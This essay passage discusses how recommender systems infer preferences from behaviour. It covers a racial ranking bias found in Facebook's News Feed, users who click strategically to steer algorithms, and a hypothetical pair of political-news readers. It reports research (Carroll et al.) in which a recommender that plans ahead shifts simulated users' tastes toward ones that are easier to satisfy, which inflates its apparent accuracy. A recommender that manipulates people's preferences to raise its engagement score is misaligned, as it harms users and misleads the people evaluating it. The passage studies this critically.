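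The team then audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 people shared their screens and looked through the first 60 items in their News Feed, rating posts by friends and other people from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Their ratings did not favor their own racial group, but Facebook ranked posts by members of that group 1.19 places higher than equally rated posts by others. In India, where the researchers defined groups by religion and studied 200 people, the difference was 1.11 places.

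Agan and colleagues found no detectable difference in People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. Respondents to a separate survey of 300 people said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. Agan and colleagues conclude that News Feed had learned a bias from its users' quick behavior, and that users did not express this bias when asked.

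The contrast between the two features is suggestive, but they differ in much more than how carefully people use them. For friend suggestions, the researchers asked how familiar each person was, which differs from asking how much someone wants to see a post. They also could not inspect the data behind either ranking. The News Feed result alone is stronger evidence than the contrast. Participants had little reason to disguise their ratings, since nobody had told them the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

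### Deliberate acts and hasty answers

The News Feed result supports the criticism of learning from quick behavior, but much behavior is slower. People subscribe to a newspaper, search for a candidate's voting record, or unfollow a commentator after weeks of irritation. A model that predicts whether someone will unfollow an account is often predicting a deliberate choice. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping sites and found that people considered some actions much more carefully than others on the same kind of platform.

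Survey answers can be as automatic as clicks when people tap them just to close the survey. A platform that ranked posts by those answers would be using stated signals, but the signals might still reflect impulse.

Kleinberg et al. suggest that platforms compare quick actions with slower ones on the same kind of content and look more closely where the two differ. Agan et al. would use a small survey to predict the gap between what people want and what they click on, then correct the ranking for everyone. For example, if people click on 30% of posts from distant friends but say they want to see 45%, the platform would raise its score for such posts by 15 points.

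People can still care about content they disapprove of, as they do when they reply to it angrily. Kleinberg et al. also warn that giving more weight to the least automatic actions reduces the bias without removing it, because even those actions are partly automatic.

### Clicks meant for the algorithm

Users sometimes click to influence what an algorithm will recommend to them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. Although every participant heard songs drawn at random from the same pool, those told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

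The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Those participants pressed the buttons more often and skipped through songs faster, as if giving up some enjoyment now to get better music later.

The listening-time group used the like and dislike buttons less than people who had been told nothing about how the algorithm worked, even though the group's instructions never mentioned the buttons. This is evidence against the possibility that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

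Some participants described using similar tactics on the apps they normally use. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feed. Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of participants use such tactics, but the figure is rough. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions.

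These tactics suggest that behavior is more than impulse, because people are planning what their feeds will show. They also weaken the claim that choices show preferences. A model that correctly predicted the thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song would be wrong about whether the listener liked it. The listener's behavior depends on a belief about the algorithm, so it could change as soon as the platform announced that likes no longer counted.

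### When a feed changes the tastes it predicts

A recommender can also become more accurate because its users change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move users toward the easier ones, even if no engineer intends it.

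They demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes drifted toward whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with particular tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender gained more by pleasing them. They compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one that planned ahead. They scored the items users chose by three sets of tastes: the ones users had at the time, the ones they had started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations.

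| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead was the best of the three when judged by the users' tastes at the time, but worthless when judged by the tastes they had started with. A platform that checked its predictions only against current behavior would see the higher score and conclude that it had come to know its users well.

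Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they say nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues shows that a feed can at least change what real people do. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Following an account is one of the more deliberate acts on a platform, so even deliberate behavior depends partly on the system that predicts it.

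A change in taste does not prove harm. Someone who discovers jazz through recommendations has also moved away from their original tastes, and may be glad of it. The penalty in the simulation would discourage this change too, unless random recommendations would have led to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether a system should serve a person's past, present or future preferences. It finds that common methods of training recommenders most closely match objectives that reward the system for influencing preferences or locking them in. Predictive accuracy can't settle which preferences to serve, because a system can be equally accurate about a taste the person welcomes and one they would have refused.

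### Two readers of political news

Omar and Helen, two hypothetical users of the same app, have both asked it for less political news. They still read about the coming election for 40 minutes every night, and the app predicts this almost perfectly. Omar finds the news tiring but wants to understand the election before he votes, while Helen regrets the time she spends reading every night.

Someone who trusts behavior would keep showing politics to both Helen and Omar and misjudge Helen, while someone who treats every such habit as an impulse would stop showing it to both and misjudge Omar. Morewedge and colleagues similarly warn that people can read sports and entertainment news for different reasons and have logs that look the same. One reader may be too tired for anything harder, while another wants something to discuss with friends.

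More detailed evidence could separate Omar from Helen.

| Evidence | Omar | Helen | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the reading starts | Often with a search for a candidate | Usually with whatever the feed puts first | The platform |
| Two weeks without recommended politics | He looks up the news himself | She reads little of it and sleeps longer | The platform, and a sleep tracker |
| The next morning's verdict | He would spend the evening the same way | She would take the evening back | The reader |
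| What "less" meant | Fewer insults, as much reporting | Less of all of it | The reader |

The platform's evidence is useful because people are poor at remembering how they came to open 30 articles. But a search does not prove that someone is reading for a reason they endorse, since an anxious person may search for polls every ten minutes and hate doing it. If Helen looked for the news during the two weeks without it, she may have valued it after all, or her habit may have been stronger than anyone had thought.

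Only the users themselves can say that Omar reads because of the election and that Helen would rather spend her evenings on something else, and either could be mistaken. Helen may feel she ought to regret the time because her friends say they regret theirs, and Omar may call a compulsion a civic duty. A platform can guard against this by asking on several mornings and about particular articles instead of political news in general. It should not be the only judge of the answers, because a company that sells advertising beside the articles has a reason to decide that Helen, like Omar, wants to keep reading.

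The platform could use Helen's answers to learn something about her that she doesn't know. Suppose she rates her regret each morning from 1 to 5, and after a month the ratings average 4.6 following evenings of televised arguments and 2.1 following evenings of written reports. Until then, she had blamed her regret on politics as a whole. If the platform showed her the pattern and she recognized it, there would be good reason to say it had understood her better than she had understood herself. It could not have found the pattern in her clicks, because she read for 40 minutes on both kinds of evening.
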